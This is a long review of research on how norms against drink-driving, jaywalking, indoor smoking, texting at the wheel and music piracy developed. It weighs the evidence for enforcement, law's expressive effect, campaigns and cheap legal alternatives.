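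Such a model can attribute the effects of other influences to advertising if those influences grew at the same time and affected drink-driving in particular, as press coverage might have done. It also showed no effect of the advertisements on casualties before 1988. Bullmore and Watkins suggest that the early advertisements laid the groundwork for the later success, but eight years of messages about risk may equally have done little.

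Broughton (1990), in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, examined the same period for the government's road research laboratory, using accident records rather than surveys. Broughton compared casualties between 10 pm and 4 am, when drink-driving is most common, with casualties during the rest of the day. On urban roads, night-time casualties fell from 22% of the daytime number in 1979 to 14% late in 1988. Broughton concluded that casualties from drink-driving had fallen by about half.

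Part of that fall came suddenly in May 1983, when courts began to accept breath tests as evidence and penalties rose. Broughton estimates that the new rules cut night-time casualties by 14%, or about 7,600 people in the first year. But night-time casualties were already falling relative to daytime ones before 1983 and kept falling long afterwards, which the new rules cannot explain. Broughton suggests the cumulative effect of publicity campaigns as one possible cause but does not test this.

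The two analyses are hard to reconcile because Broughton found a fairly steady improvement from 1980, in years when the agency's own model shows no effect from advertising. Either the model misses an early effect, or something else was responsible, such as the growing number of breath tests. *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain* (Snortum, 1990) reviewed the 1970s and 1980s and could not attribute the improvement directly to any one cause, but found circumstantial evidence for some mixture of legal threat, public education and moral persuasion. The British record probably cannot separate their effects, because all three were increasing together.

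### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In the United States, experts knew about the harm for years before the public became angry about it. A 1968 report estimated that alcohol was involved in 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, a short history by the physician and historian Lerner, describes how drivers who killed people still pleaded guilty to minor offences. In 1980, a driver with several previous convictions killed a 13-year-old girl in California, and her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

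By 1985 the organization had more than 300 chapters and 600,000 volunteers. States had passed over 700 new drunk-driving laws by the mid-1980s, and in 1984 Congress used highway funding to push them to raise the drinking age to 21. Lightner gave people a victim they could picture rather than new facts about alcohol and driving, and the public response fits the finding by Feinberg and colleagues that evidence of harm has little effect until it arouses feeling.

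Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, traced how opinion and behaviour changed between 1978 and 1995. The share of Americans who were very concerned about drunk driving rose from 67% in 1979 to 91% in 1982, as news coverage peaked. Yanovitzky had no direct measure of disapproval for the whole period, so he used high-school seniors' disapproval of binge drinking, which closely tracked their disapproval of drunk driving in the years when surveys asked about both. Disapproval of binge drinking rose by only about 10% in 17 years, and the burst of news coverage hardly altered its pace. This suggests that a news campaign can raise public concern much faster than it changes moral judgments.

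In Yanovitzky's analysis, the news affected drivers mainly through politicians, who responded to heavy coverage by passing the kinds of laws it promoted. More legislation and enforcement was associated with less drunk driving among drivers under 35. Their behaviour changed most, with drunk driving falling by about two-thirds among those aged 21 to 34. Growing disapproval had a detectable effect only on drivers aged 35 and over, who had rarely driven drunk before and changed little. These estimates rest on 17 yearly observations and could easily change with better data, but they give little support to the idea that disapproval caused most of the decline in drunk driving in America.

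Telephone surveys of California drivers in 1983, 1986 and 1994 show the same trend as the national figures. By 1994 drivers reported much less drinking before driving, and more of them thought it morally wrong to drive after heavy drinking. They also knew the law better, were somewhat more likely to expect unpleasant consequences, and thought their friends and relatives more likely to disapprove. The surveys don't establish why drinking before driving declined, since any of these changes in knowledge and attitudes could have caused it.

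*Deterrence and Prevention of Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (Berger, Snortum and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 4,316 drivers in Norway, Australia and the United States. Restraint based on conscience and habit was strongest among Norwegians, while Australians relied more on the fear of punishment. Both kinds of restraint were fairly weak among Americans. Norway had set a blood alcohol limit before the Second World War, so its drivers had had about fifty years to get used to one. However, Ross found no adequate proof that the early Scandinavian laws had worked, and Norway's strong temperance movement may have mattered as much. Attitudes could also harden without a campaign like Lightner's. *Public attitudes toward traffic law enforcement* (Hurst, 1982) reports that surveys in New Zealand already showed growing hostility to drunk drivers by 1978.

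### Fear of punishment and fear of being abnormal

*How the war on drunk driving was won* (2024), a magazine essay on crime and norms in Works in Progress, describes a study by the economist Benjamin Hansen that comes close to isolating the effect of punishment on drunk drivers. It used more than half a million police records from Washington State, where the limit was 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Drivers can't control their blood alcohol to a thousandth of a percentage point, so it was largely chance whether a driver near the limit measured 0.079% or 0.080%, but those at 0.080% faced much harsher treatment. The police later caught about 10% of those just over the limit driving drunk again, compared with 12% of those just under it.

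Punishment cut repeat offending by about a sixth. This probably understates the total deterrent effect, because drivers just under the limit had also been frightened. The study also leaves out people who stayed sober for fear of a police stop.

Works in Progress argues that deterrence cannot explain most of a five-fold fall in drunk driving, and that changing norms must account for much of the rest. Death counts exaggerate the fall. British drink-driving deaths dropped from 1,450 in 1980 to 220 in 2020, but all road deaths also dropped, from about 6,000 to 1,500, partly because cars and hospitals improved. Drink-driving's share of road deaths fell only from about 24% to 15%. The British tracking surveys are better evidence for the claim because safer cars do not affect them, and they also show a five-fold fall, from 15% to 3%, in the share of men driving after six units or more.

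Enforcement also increased much more than the Washington comparison can reflect. British police gave about 100,000 breath tests in 1971 and 800,000 in 1998. In a London study that the essay cites, each 10% increase in police activity reduced street crime by 3% to 4%. If drink-drivers responded to breath tests in the same proportion, an eightfold increase would roughly halve the offence. This is a crude extrapolation from a much smaller increase in policing, but it suggests that enforcement could explain a good part of the British decline. Norms and other causes would then explain the rest, which amounts to more than another halving.

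The essay also gives a reason why the effects of fear and norms are hard to separate. It describes conditional offenders, who break a law while doing so seems normal but stop when it begins to look deviant, and persistent offenders, who carry on regardless. When the police catch more people, some conditional offenders stop out of fear. The offence then becomes rarer and looks more shameful, so others stop even though they were never in much danger of arrest. In experiments by Horne and colleagues, people expected less disapproval of an act when they thought it was common, which supports one step in this explanation.

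On this account, the 1967 Act may have failed to start the cycle because the fear faded too early. Three months after it came into force, 48% of drivers still admitted to drinking and driving, too many for the habit to look deviant. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly on drink-driving in Britain.

Researchers ran a campaign in Montana in 2002 and 2003 to test whether changing the perceived norm could reduce drink-driving by itself. They placed advertisements on television, radio and posters in the west of the state and none in the east, with the middle as a buffer. The advertisements featured the accurate statistic that four out of five young adults did not drink and drive, rather than crashes or arrests. Before the campaign, young Montanans believed that only 30% of their peers always arranged a sober driver when they went out drinking, but over 40% said that they did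 so themselves.

Afterwards, young adults in the west put the figure for their peers at just under 40%, while estimates in the east hardly changed. Those in the west also became more likely than those in the east to say they used a sober driver, and alcohol-related road deaths fell slightly in the west compared with the east. The two regions may have differed in other ways, and the main results are self-reported. The study is still better evidence than the British campaigns offer, because it had a comparison group.

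The method depends on most people already avoiding the habit. In Britain in 1979, an accurate advertisement would have reassured offenders by showing that nearly two-thirds of young men drank and drove every week. Governments may have to reduce a common misuse by other means before they can truthfully say that most people avoid it.

### How walking in the street became a fault

Campaigns can also move blame onto the people a technology harms. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes one such campaign in early twentieth-century American cities. Around 1910, people on foot crossed city streets wherever they liked, children played in them, and judges generally expected drivers to look out for both. When cars began to kill thousands of people a year, many newspapers and grieving parents blamed the drivers. Some cities held parades or put up monuments for children killed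 by cars.

In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that kept it below 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Norton argues that the threat pushed car makers, dealers and motoring clubs to organize nationally and to shift attention from drivers' speed to pedestrians' carelessness.

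The word "jaywalker" was useful to campaigners. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to know how to cross a city street. Boy Scouts handed out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and an official of the Automobile Club of Southern California argued that ridicule from fellow citizens worked better than any other method. The car makers' trade association offered newspapers a free service that wrote accident stories from basic details, often blaming the pedestrian. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and a model law based on them spread to other cities from 1928. By about 1930, most city people accepted that the roadway belonged to cars.

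This took roughly 20 years, much less time than the British norm against drink-driving took. The campaigners had money and a single aim, and anyone who broke the rule risked being killed by a car. Fear may explain much of the new behaviour. Norton relies on newspapers, laws and the records of motoring groups. Pollsters were not yet asking such questions, so nobody knows how many pedestrians came to feel guilty about crossing in the wrong place. Americans still jaywalk constantly, and New York City made it legal in 2024.

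Blame seems to have changed more deeply than conduct. Half a century later, a drunk driver killed Candy Lightner's daughter as she walked beside a road, and Lerner recounts that police and prosecutors still said victims like her had been "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

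## Law: smoking bans and phones at the wheel

Attitudes changed more after the bans on smoking in pubs and restaurants than after Britain's breath-test law of 1967. Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for a law's influence on what people think is acceptable, separate from the fear of punishment. This effect is hard to measure because legislators tend to act when opinion is already changing and newspapers are reporting heavily on the harm that prompted the law.

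One way to look for the effect of law on norms is to study a law with almost no punishment attached. Four Swiss cantons used to fine people who did not vote, in most cases less than a dollar. Turnout fell when the cantons abolished the duty to vote, and the loss of such a small fine can hardly explain the drop. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, cite this result, by the economist Patricia Funk, but note that it shows only a change in behaviour. Funk did not measure what people thought of non-voters.

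### How a law can change a norm

A new law gives people some evidence of what others think. Few of us know how our neighbours feel about smoking in restaurants, and a vote in parliament to ban it suggests that many of them object. This can change the perceived norm as soon as people hear the news, though less so if they believe lobbyists wrote the law. Some people also think it wrong to break any law, so for them an act becomes wrong on the day it becomes illegal.

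A law can also make an act rarer, and a rare act attracts attention. If Horne and colleagues are right about common acts, an act may come to look worse as it becomes less common. This takes longer than sending a signal and depends on enforcement, because people who see a law openly broken may conclude that nobody minds.

Habits change most slowly. A smoker who has to step outside for several years may stop reaching for a cigarette with every drink, and may eventually find it odd that anyone smoked indoors. Such a habit can spread without much moral feeling, so it is hard to distinguish from an internalized norm until the law lapses or people go somewhere it does not apply.

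### Just legal and just illegal

The most careful test of the expressive effect compares acts that are almost identical except that one is legal and the other isn't. Selling beer to someone aged 17 years and 11 months does about as much harm as selling it to someone two months older, so without a minimum age of 18, people would presumably judge the two sales alike. If they judge them very differently, the law is the likely cause.

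Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) applied this idea to 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, describes the British experiments in detail. Participants read short stories about five situations with a legal limit and rated each person's behavior from very appropriate to very inappropriate. In one story a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth known locally as a vandal, and in another a woman drives home after a night out. Everyone in the stories knows the limit and can check which side of it they are on.

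Each participant saw only one version of each story, so nobody could compare the legal and illegal versions. Ten other stories, such as one about refusing money to a beggar, helped hide the purpose of the study. Most participants were asked what others thought, and a random fifth of them could win £30 by matching the most common answer. Another group gave their own opinions without a prize.

The researchers scored the four possible answers from +1 to −1, so adjacent answers are 0.67 apart. The table shows how much the average rating fell between the versions closest to the limit, across three British samples totaling 1,248 people.

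| Act | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with a younger person | Aged 16 years 1 month | Aged 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth | Aged 18 years 1 month | Aged 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €100 under the limit | €100 over the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
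| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

For the first three acts, crossing the limit lowered the average rating by more than a full step. Ratings hardly changed between two ages or sums of money on the same side of the limit. The researchers estimated that, in the general population, the law affected judgments of driving about half as much as judgments of the other acts, after allowing for the gradual fall in ratings as drivers go faster or drink more. Among 197 students, they could not distinguish the effect on speeding from zero, and the effect on drink-driving was borderline.

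Lane and colleagues explain the sharp falls by what an illegal act reveals about a person. Suppose an act is worth 10 to the person doing it and does 2 units of harm to others, and people differ in how heavily they weigh such harm. Without a law, everyone with a weight below 5 will do it. If a law adds an expected penalty of 4, only people with a weight below 3 will. Those who break the law are therefore less considerate, on average, than those who would do the same thing legally, and onlookers can reasonably think worse of them. The full model also counts the damage a criminal record does to someone's reputation as a further penalty.

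An experiment with another 2,767 people supported this explanation. Participants judged people who had narrowly broken the law to be less trustworthy, honest and altruistic than people who had narrowly complied with it. The model may also explain why the driving laws had less effect. Participants thought that drivers could easily break these laws by accident and that police would struggle to measure small violations, and an offence that may be a mistake is weaker evidence of a person's character.

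The researchers also checked whether people would react to any limit that a story mentioned. They added invented limits, such as a 75 mph motorway limit proposed in a petition, and in seven of ten tests these had no reliable effect. Drink-driving was the main exception. When the story mentioned scientists who favoured a limit of 0.075%, one of the two measures of norms fell as much at that level as at the legal limit. People may be unsure how much alcohol is too much, and so take an expert's number as seriously as a legislator's.

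The effect also appeared outside Britain, including among 248 Chinese students, although China has a weaker rule of law. In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with about 4,000 residents of Florida and Texas, and varied the race or sex of the people in the stories. The law generally had strong effects, which were similar across groups in 11 of 12 stories. The exception was illegal gun ownership, which the law stigmatized more when the owner was black.

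These experiments measure what participants thought of strangers while reading for a few minutes. People gave similar ratings whether they reported their own opinions or guessed at other people's, so the law affects more than the perceived norm. But people who call someone else's act inappropriate would not necessarily feel guilty about doing it themselves. The laws in the stories had also been in force for years, so the results cannot show how fast opinion changed when they were new. The design also misses broader changes. For example, drivers who tolerate 74 mph under a 70 mph limit might object to it if the limit fell to 65.

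### How smoking indoors became unacceptable

Smoking bans provide the missing history, but not as clean a comparison. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1986 another Surgeon General's report concluded that other people's smoke can cause lung cancer and other diseases in healthy non-smokers. The time it took for a norm against smoking near others to develop should therefore be measured from 1986 or a few years earlier, when the first evidence appeared. By 1999, when Rozin and Singh published their survey on disgust at smoking, lawsuits were exposing what tobacco companies had known.

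California's government tried to change opinion before it changed the law. According to UC San Diego, the state's tobacco programme ran advertisements in which bar workers described their experience of smoke, and also approached bar owners and employees directly. Bar workers were sympathetic victims because, unlike customers, they could not leave a smoky room. In the late 1990s California became the first place in the world to ban smoking in bars.

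In June 2026, David Strong and colleagues at the university published a new scale of how willing people are to restrict smoking, based on answers from 1.5 million people in all 50 states. Government interviewers had asked them between 1992 and 2022 whether smoking should be allowed in hospitals, workplaces, restaurants, bars, casinos and other places. Support for restrictions rose steadily over the 30 years, especially for indoor places, and was always strongest for hospitals and playgrounds.

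Bans could have affected opinion even though national support rose steadily. States passed their laws in different years, so support could have jumped in each state without a visible jump in the national average. The study also found less smoking in states with more support for restrictions, and presents this as encouragement for campaigns to change norms. But smokers are less likely to support restrictions, so a state with fewer smokers would show more support even if nobody's opinion had changed.

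### Scotland before and after its ban

Scotland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and most other enclosed public places on 26 March 2006. Wales and Northern Ireland followed in April 2007 and England that July, so for a year smokers elsewhere in the UK could serve as a comparison. For *A longitudinal study of policy effect (smoke-free legislation) on smoking norms*, Brown, Moodie and Hastings interviewed 507 smokers in Scotland and 507 in the rest of the UK about a month before the Scottish ban, and tried to reach the same people a year later.

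To measure how unacceptable smoking seemed, they asked smokers whether society disapproved of it, whether people important to them thought they should not smoke, and whether there were fewer places where they felt comfortable smoking. They used two questions to measure support for a ban in pubs. Higher scores mean that smoking seemed less acceptable or that smokers were more in favour of a ban.

| Smokers' average scores | Scotland, 2006 | Scotland, 2007 | Rest of UK, 2006 | Rest of UK, 2007 |
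|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking seems unacceptable (1–5) | 2.21 | 3.27 | 2.28 | 3.21 |
| Support for a ban in pubs (1–4) | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.34 | 2.54 |

Smoking came to seem much less acceptable in both places, and to almost the same degree. *Impact of Scotland's smoke-free public spaces legislation 20 years on* (Riches, Buckton and Reid, 2026), a review for Scotland's public health agency, cites the study as evidence that the law changed smoking norms. However, the gap between the Scottish and other smokers in 2007 was well within what chance would produce. The similarity is more striking because one of the questions was about having fewer places to smoke, and the ban itself should have made Scottish smokers more likely to agree with it.

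Smokers elsewhere in the UK had probably heard a lot about the Scottish ban and knew that their own was coming, so they may have received the same signal about public opinion without living under the law. If so, the signal could have changed the perceived norm across the UK, while a year of having to smoke outside added little. Only about half of the original smokers took part in the second interview, and a rise of nearly a full point in one year is large enough to raise doubts about the measure. Support for a ban did grow more in Scotland, but the difference was only about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

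The ban had a much larger effect on behaviour in pubs. Within two months, fine particles in the air of 41 Scottish pubs fell by 86%, to about the level outdoors. Interviews with owners and staff suggest that bars enforced the rules mainly because they feared prosecution. Customers who at first resented the ban came to accept it, partly out of consideration for staff and other customers. Some smokers said they felt ashamed of standing outside in public view. Riches and colleagues describe this as an unintended stigma, though it is also the kind of feeling a strong norm produces.

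Scotland's ban had only a brief effect on smoking itself. According to *Impact of Scottish Smoke-Free Legislation on Smoking Quit Attempts and Prevalence*, prescriptions for nicotine replacement rose sharply about three months before the ban and returned to their earlier level within a year after it. The share of people who smoked fell by 1.7 percentage points, then returned to its previous trend. The study suggests that the ban led people who already meant to quit to do so sooner. *The impact of smokefree legislation in Scotland* (Hyland, Hassan and colleagues, 2009) found no difference in quitting between Scotland and the rest of the UK.

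Smoking at home is a better test of whether people internalized the norm, because the ban did not cover homes. In interviews with 50 Scots who smoked or lived with a smoker, most said they restricted smoking at home, mainly to protect children. More schoolchildren reported living in completely smoke-free homes after the ban. But non-smokers reported no less exposure to smoke at home, and the comparison with the rest of the UK found no change in smoking at home. The norm may have begun to spread beyond places where the law applied, but the evidence is mixed.

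### Whether the law led or followed

Public health researchers disagree about whether public support comes before smoke-free laws or after them. *Do health policy advisors know what the public wants?* contrasts the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which holds that democracies often need public support before they can pass such laws, with researchers who think support grows once people have experienced the benefits. Both views could be right about different stages.

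Before most of the bans, many people already agreed with them. *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* reports that about three-quarters of Irish bar workers said before their country's ban that it was needed to protect workers' health, and over 90% said so afterwards. In Scotland, bar workers' agreement with the law rose from 69% to 79%. Both groups may have been more supportive of a ban than the trade as a whole. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* acknowledges that 55% of the bar managers approached for the Scottish study refused to take part, perhaps in protest.

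French surveys followed opinion for longer. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, support for smoke-free restaurants among smokers rose from 52.8% before the law to 77.4% a year afterwards and 87.9% after five years. Among non-smokers it rose from 79.5% to 94%. The gap between the groups shrank from 27 percentage points to 6, and most of the change came from people who had been reluctant. The surveys had no comparison group, and some of the growth would probably have happened without the law, as it did among English smokers before their ban.

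Support has also grown after other tobacco laws. *Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK* reports that approval of the flavour ban rose once it took effect, as it had for picture warnings, plain packaging and a ban on shop displays. This pattern may mean that people partly get used to a rule whatever its merits. They may also notice that the harm opponents predicted has not occurred. In Scotland, for instance, there was no sign that smokers moved their smoking from pubs to their homes.

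A ban can reduce smoking where disapproval is still weak. *Denormalization, Smoke-Free Air Policy, and Tobacco Use among Young Adults* (Kelly, Vuolo and colleagues, 2018) combined American data on young people's smoking, local bans and how many people thought smoking in nightlife venues completely unacceptable. Bans and disapproval had distinct effects, and bans reduced smoking, particularly social smoking, even in places with less disapproval. Tighter rules don't always make smokers more critical of smoking, however. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* examined daily smokers in four countries and questions how closely their norms follow policy. It also reports that British youths became less likely to think smoking was OK over a similar period, contrary to the trend among the daily smokers.

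The order of events suggests that campaigns and evidence of harm persuaded a majority, and that the bans then helped persuade many of the rest. The Scottish comparison suggests that the law itself strengthened the norm only modestly, at least in the first year. The law's main effect was to make nearly everyone behave as the majority already wanted.

### Phones at the wheel

Laws against using a hand-held phone while driving started with similar advantages. In 1997 Redelmeier and Tibshirani linked phone calls at the wheel to a crash risk four times as high. In 2001 New York became the first US state to ban hand-held calls by drivers, and in 2007 Washington became the first to ban texting at the wheel. Nearly every state now bans texting while driving, and more than half ban drivers from holding a phone at all. Britain banned hand-held phone use at the wheel in December 2003.

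Few people defend typing messages at the wheel, yet 28% of the American drivers surveyed by Zhang and Steinbach for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2025 had done it in the past month. Only 6% of drivers did not expect disapproval, so at least 22% must have typed a message while expecting it. That is nearly four in five of those who had typed one, so ignorance of the norm cannot explain most of the behaviour.

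Banning phone use at the wheel tells drivers little about what others think, because they already know that others disapprove. Phone use also remains too common to look odd, since anyone can see drivers doing it at traffic lights. In Scottish pubs, by contrast, smoke disappeared within weeks of the ban, so anyone who lit up afterwards would have stood out.

The smoking ban also interrupted the habit in a way that phone laws do not. Pubs took away the ashtrays and smokers had to go outside for a cigarette, whereas a driver's phone stays within reach and keeps lighting up with messages. Most texts sent at the wheel do no harm, and each of these may make the next seem less risky.

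Enforcement differs just as much. A publican who let customers smoke risked prosecution, so every pub had someone present with a reason to object. A driver alone in a car has no one to object, and a police officer has to notice a phone that may be in the driver's lap. In experiments by Lane and colleagues, the law had less effect on judgments when people thought a violation was hard to measure or easy to commit by accident. Typing a message is deliberate, so the more likely problem with phone bans is that violations are hard to detect.

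By the 2025 survey, eighteen years after the first texting ban, disapproval of texting at the wheel was widespread, but many drivers still did it. The norm was not yet fully internalized, so the total time this takes is still unknown.

### Laws ahead of opinion

A law is less likely to change a norm if the people who must enforce it do not believe in it, as happened with Britain's breath tests in the late 1960s. Scotland's smoking ban met more resistance in poorer communities, where more people smoked and pub owners feared losing customers. Violations were more common there and in rural areas, although compliance was high nationally.

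In December 2014 Scotland cut its drink-drive limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, with the same penalties and little extra enforcement, while the rest of the UK kept the old limit. In *None for the Road*, Francesconi and James found no effect on drink-driving or collisions, which they attributed to weak enforcement and the lack of cheap alternatives to driving. This is evidence against the idea that a new limit can change behaviour merely by expressing disapproval. Opinion may still have hardened, since drivers can come to disapprove of drink-driving well before they stop doing it.

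## Lawsuits: file sharing and tobacco

The state enforces bans on smoking in pubs and using a phone at the wheel, but many other harms reach a court only when somebody sues. A lawsuit against a user punishes that person and warns everyone else, much as a fine does. A lawsuit against a company can also force it to hand over internal documents, and damages make it pay for harm that others used to bear. The American recording industry sued thousands of people for sharing music, while American states sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers.

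### Why copying a song did not feel like theft

Napster, which Shawn Fanning created in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. In the summer of 2000, pollsters telephoned 2,109 American adults for Pew Research Center's *78% of those who download music online don't think they are stealing* (2000). Among internet users, 53% said downloading music was not stealing and 31% said it was. Most of the 238 downloaders in the sample did not care whether the music was under copyright. The survey's director said downloaders compared downloading to swapping cassettes with friends, while record companies compared it to taking a CD from a shop.

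Students treated illegal downloading and shoplifting differently even when researchers described them in parallel. *To students, music piracy and shoplifting are worlds apart* (2011), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln summary, describes a study in which Twila Wingrove and colleagues asked nearly 200 undergraduates about a fellow student who either shoplifted a CD or downloaded one illegally. Those who read about shoplifting gave much more weight to every reason for obeying the law, including morality, the views of family and friends, and fear of getting caught. The researchers suggest that downloading seems harmless because no object goes missing and nobody is physically at risk.

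Ignorance of the law is not a good explanation for why people accept file sharing. Ciesielska and Jemielniak (2022), in *Fairness in digital sharing*, interviewed 50 judges, attorneys and other legal professionals who were studying for a master's degree at Harvard. The interviewees found digital piracy quite acceptable, especially between friends and when nobody made money from it. They had volunteered through a Facebook group, so they may have been unusually relaxed about piracy.

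People had norms about copying, but these norms did not match the law. In a survey in the United States and Germany described by Infojustice, respondents widely considered copying among friends and family reasonable. Few supported making files available to strangers, and hardly anyone supported selling copied DVDs. Among people aged 18 to 29, copying from friends supplied nearly as much of their music collections as free downloads did.

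The legal scholar Mark Schultz calls informal rules about copying "copynorms". In *Copynorms* (2006), he argues that copyright can work only if most people comply because they think it right, since copying is easy and hard to detect. His *Fear and Norms and Rock & Roll* (2006) describes how fans of "jam bands", groups known for long improvised concerts, scrupulously respect the bands' limits on copying. Many of these bands let fans record and trade their concerts, so the fans may see the remaining limits as a fair bargain.

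### Suing the listeners

At first the industry sued Napster rather than listeners, because it feared the bad publicity of treating its customers as criminals. A court order led Napster to shut down its network in July 2001. *Lesson Spurned?* (Bachmann, 2007) calls this a Pyrrhic victory. Press coverage of the case had made file sharing famous, and some of the networks that replaced Napster had no central servers to close.

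In April 2003 the recording industry sued four students who had built search engines for files on their campus networks, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the suits. Later that year it sued 261 individual file sharers. It also offered an amnesty to people who came forward, deleted their files and promised to stop. By December 2008, when it announced an end to the mass suits, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people.

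Bachmann compared three national telephone surveys, each with around 1,400 internet users. The share who downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to about 14% at the end of the year, just after the first lawsuits. By early 2005 it had risen to 22%. The share who let others copy files of any kind from their computers hardly changed in 2003 and then rose to 24%, slightly more than before the lawsuits.

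The survey questions did not distinguish legal from illegal files. Apple had opened its online music shop in April 2003, so some of the recovery probably came from people who had started paying for music. Some of the earlier fall may have come from people who kept downloading but would no longer admit it to a telephone interviewer. Even so, the fall and recovery resemble the short-lived effect of Britain's 1967 breath-test law.

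Few people who stopped using file-sharing networks for music said they did so because they had decided it was wrong. In the 2005 survey, 10% gave that reason, while 26% said they were afraid of getting into trouble and about 40% gave practical reasons, such as viruses or slow downloads. Only 142 people answered the question, so the percentages are rough.

The suits may have turned file sharers further against copyright. Depoorter and Vanneste (2006), in *Norms and Enforcement*, report that experienced users had internalized an anti-copyright norm, which grew stronger as enforcement increased. They would then download more whenever enforcement lapsed. People who had never shared files did not react this way to severe penalties, but learning about enforcement made them more likely to believe that others were downloading. If an act looks less wrong when it seems common, as Horne and colleagues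 found, each headline about lawsuits could have weakened the norm that the industry wanted to build. Depoorter and Vanneste present this conflict between deterrence and norms as a hypothesis, which their study cannot confirm.

### Penalties and moral appeals

Feldman and Nadler (2005), in *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, tested which part of a law changes the perceived norm. They asked 240 American undergraduates how students in general would behave. A control group received no extra information. Other students read a university policy stating that file sharing was illegal, and some of these also read about formal penalties such as suspension, about the university posting offenders' names on a website, or about the moral reasons for not sharing files.

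Neither the statement that file sharing was illegal nor the moral appeal made much difference, but the threats of suspension and public shaming each made students view file sharing more negatively. Lane and colleagues, by contrast, found that illegality strongly affected how people judged an act. Most of the acts in their stories broke laws that people expect the authorities to enforce, whereas students knew that file sharing was illegal and that almost everyone got away with it. The file-sharing experiment measured what students thought about a hypothetical policy on one occasion, so it is evidence about perceived norms, not guilt.

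In Sweden, a law known as IPRED took effect on 1 April 2009, letting copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify suspected file sharers. Svensson and Larsson (2012), in *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe*, surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 15 to 25 shortly before the law and a different 1,000 six months after it. The share who said they never downloaded illegally rose from 21.6% to 38.9%, and the share who said they did so daily fell from 10.6% to 6.4%. Copyright owners had barely used the law by then, because internet providers were challenging it in court, so the threat alone seems to have reduced reported illegal downloading.

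Svensson and Larsson measured the social norm by asking how much nine kinds of people, such as parents, friends and teachers, would mind if the respondent downloaded illegally, and how much the respondent cared what they thought. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. The norm against file sharing scored at the bottom of the scale both before and after the law. In an earlier Swedish study that used the same method, the norm against speeding scored 3.76 and the norm against drink-driving 4.80.

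The norm against file sharing seems to have strengthened slightly from almost nothing, so Svensson and Larsson's conclusion that the law deterred people without changing the norm is probably too strong. The disapproval that respondents expected rose for all nine kinds of people they were asked about, from an average of 1.92 to 2.27. Svensson and Larsson call this rise statistically insignificant, but their reported result matches a test on the nine averages alone, as if only nine people had answered each survey. The share of respondents who thought file sharing wrong simply because it was illegal also rose, from 24% to 30%, which they do treat as a reliable change.

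Other events may have influenced the answers. In the same month, a Swedish court sentenced four men linked to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, to a year in prison. Two months later, a party that wanted to legalize file sharing won over 7% of the Swedish vote in the European elections, which suggests that some people resented the crackdown.

### Conscience or cheap streaming

American opinion has shifted only a little since Napster. *Most People Don't Share Their Netflix Password* (Nichols, 2017) reports a poll of 2,200 adults that can be compared with the 2000 survey, although it asked about pirating films and television as well as music.

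| Survey | Respondents | Stealing | Not stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2000 | Internet users | 31% | 53% |
| Pew, 2000 | All adults | 35% | 40% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | All adults | 46% | 35% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | Aged 18–29 | 34% | 44% |

However, the trade magazine Dealerscope reports that the share of US internet households calling piracy acceptable rose from 14% in 2019 to 23% in 2022. In Norway, half of people under 30 at least partly accepted piracy when legal sources cost too much, according to TechSpot.

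Europeans are stricter overall. The EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) surveyed 25,824 people for *European Citizens and Intellectual Property* (2023), and 72% rejected the idea that high prices justify using illegal sources. But 46% of people aged 15 to 24 accepted it, compared with 18% of those aged 65 and over, and a third of the younger group said they had intentionally used illegal sources in the past year.

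Many people who think piracy is wrong do it anyway, like drivers who disapprove of texting at the wheel but still text. *The Price of Piracy*, a 2026 report by Brazzill, McCauley and Oakley for a British anti-piracy campaign, found that 42% of illegal streamers understood that streaming illegally was ethically wrong, and more than half of these expected to continue. In a 2012 Australian industry survey cited by Infojustice, 49% of persistent illegal downloaders agreed that piracy was theft, but 74% said they did not think much about their own part in the problem.

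Music piracy nevertheless fell by about 75% in Europe after 2017, according to RouteNote, a music distributor that drew on EUIPO data. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman, 2024) measured piracy by visits to pirate websites. In 2023, each internet user made an average of 10.2 visits a month, of which 5.1 were for television and only 0.6 for music. The average fell to 9.2 in 2024, according to a later report with the same title (Bornas Cayuela, 2026).

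Legal alternatives are a likelier explanation than conscience for the fall in music piracy. If conscience had been the main cause, television piracy should have fallen too, since it is hard to see why people would feel guilty about one and not the other. One cheap subscription gives a listener nearly all popular music, but a viewer needs several to watch the most popular series. Bornas Cayuela and colleagues found that countries with more legal television channels had less television piracy, and that awareness of legal films was associated with less film piracy. However, countries with more permissive attitudes also had more music piracy, so attitudes probably played some part.

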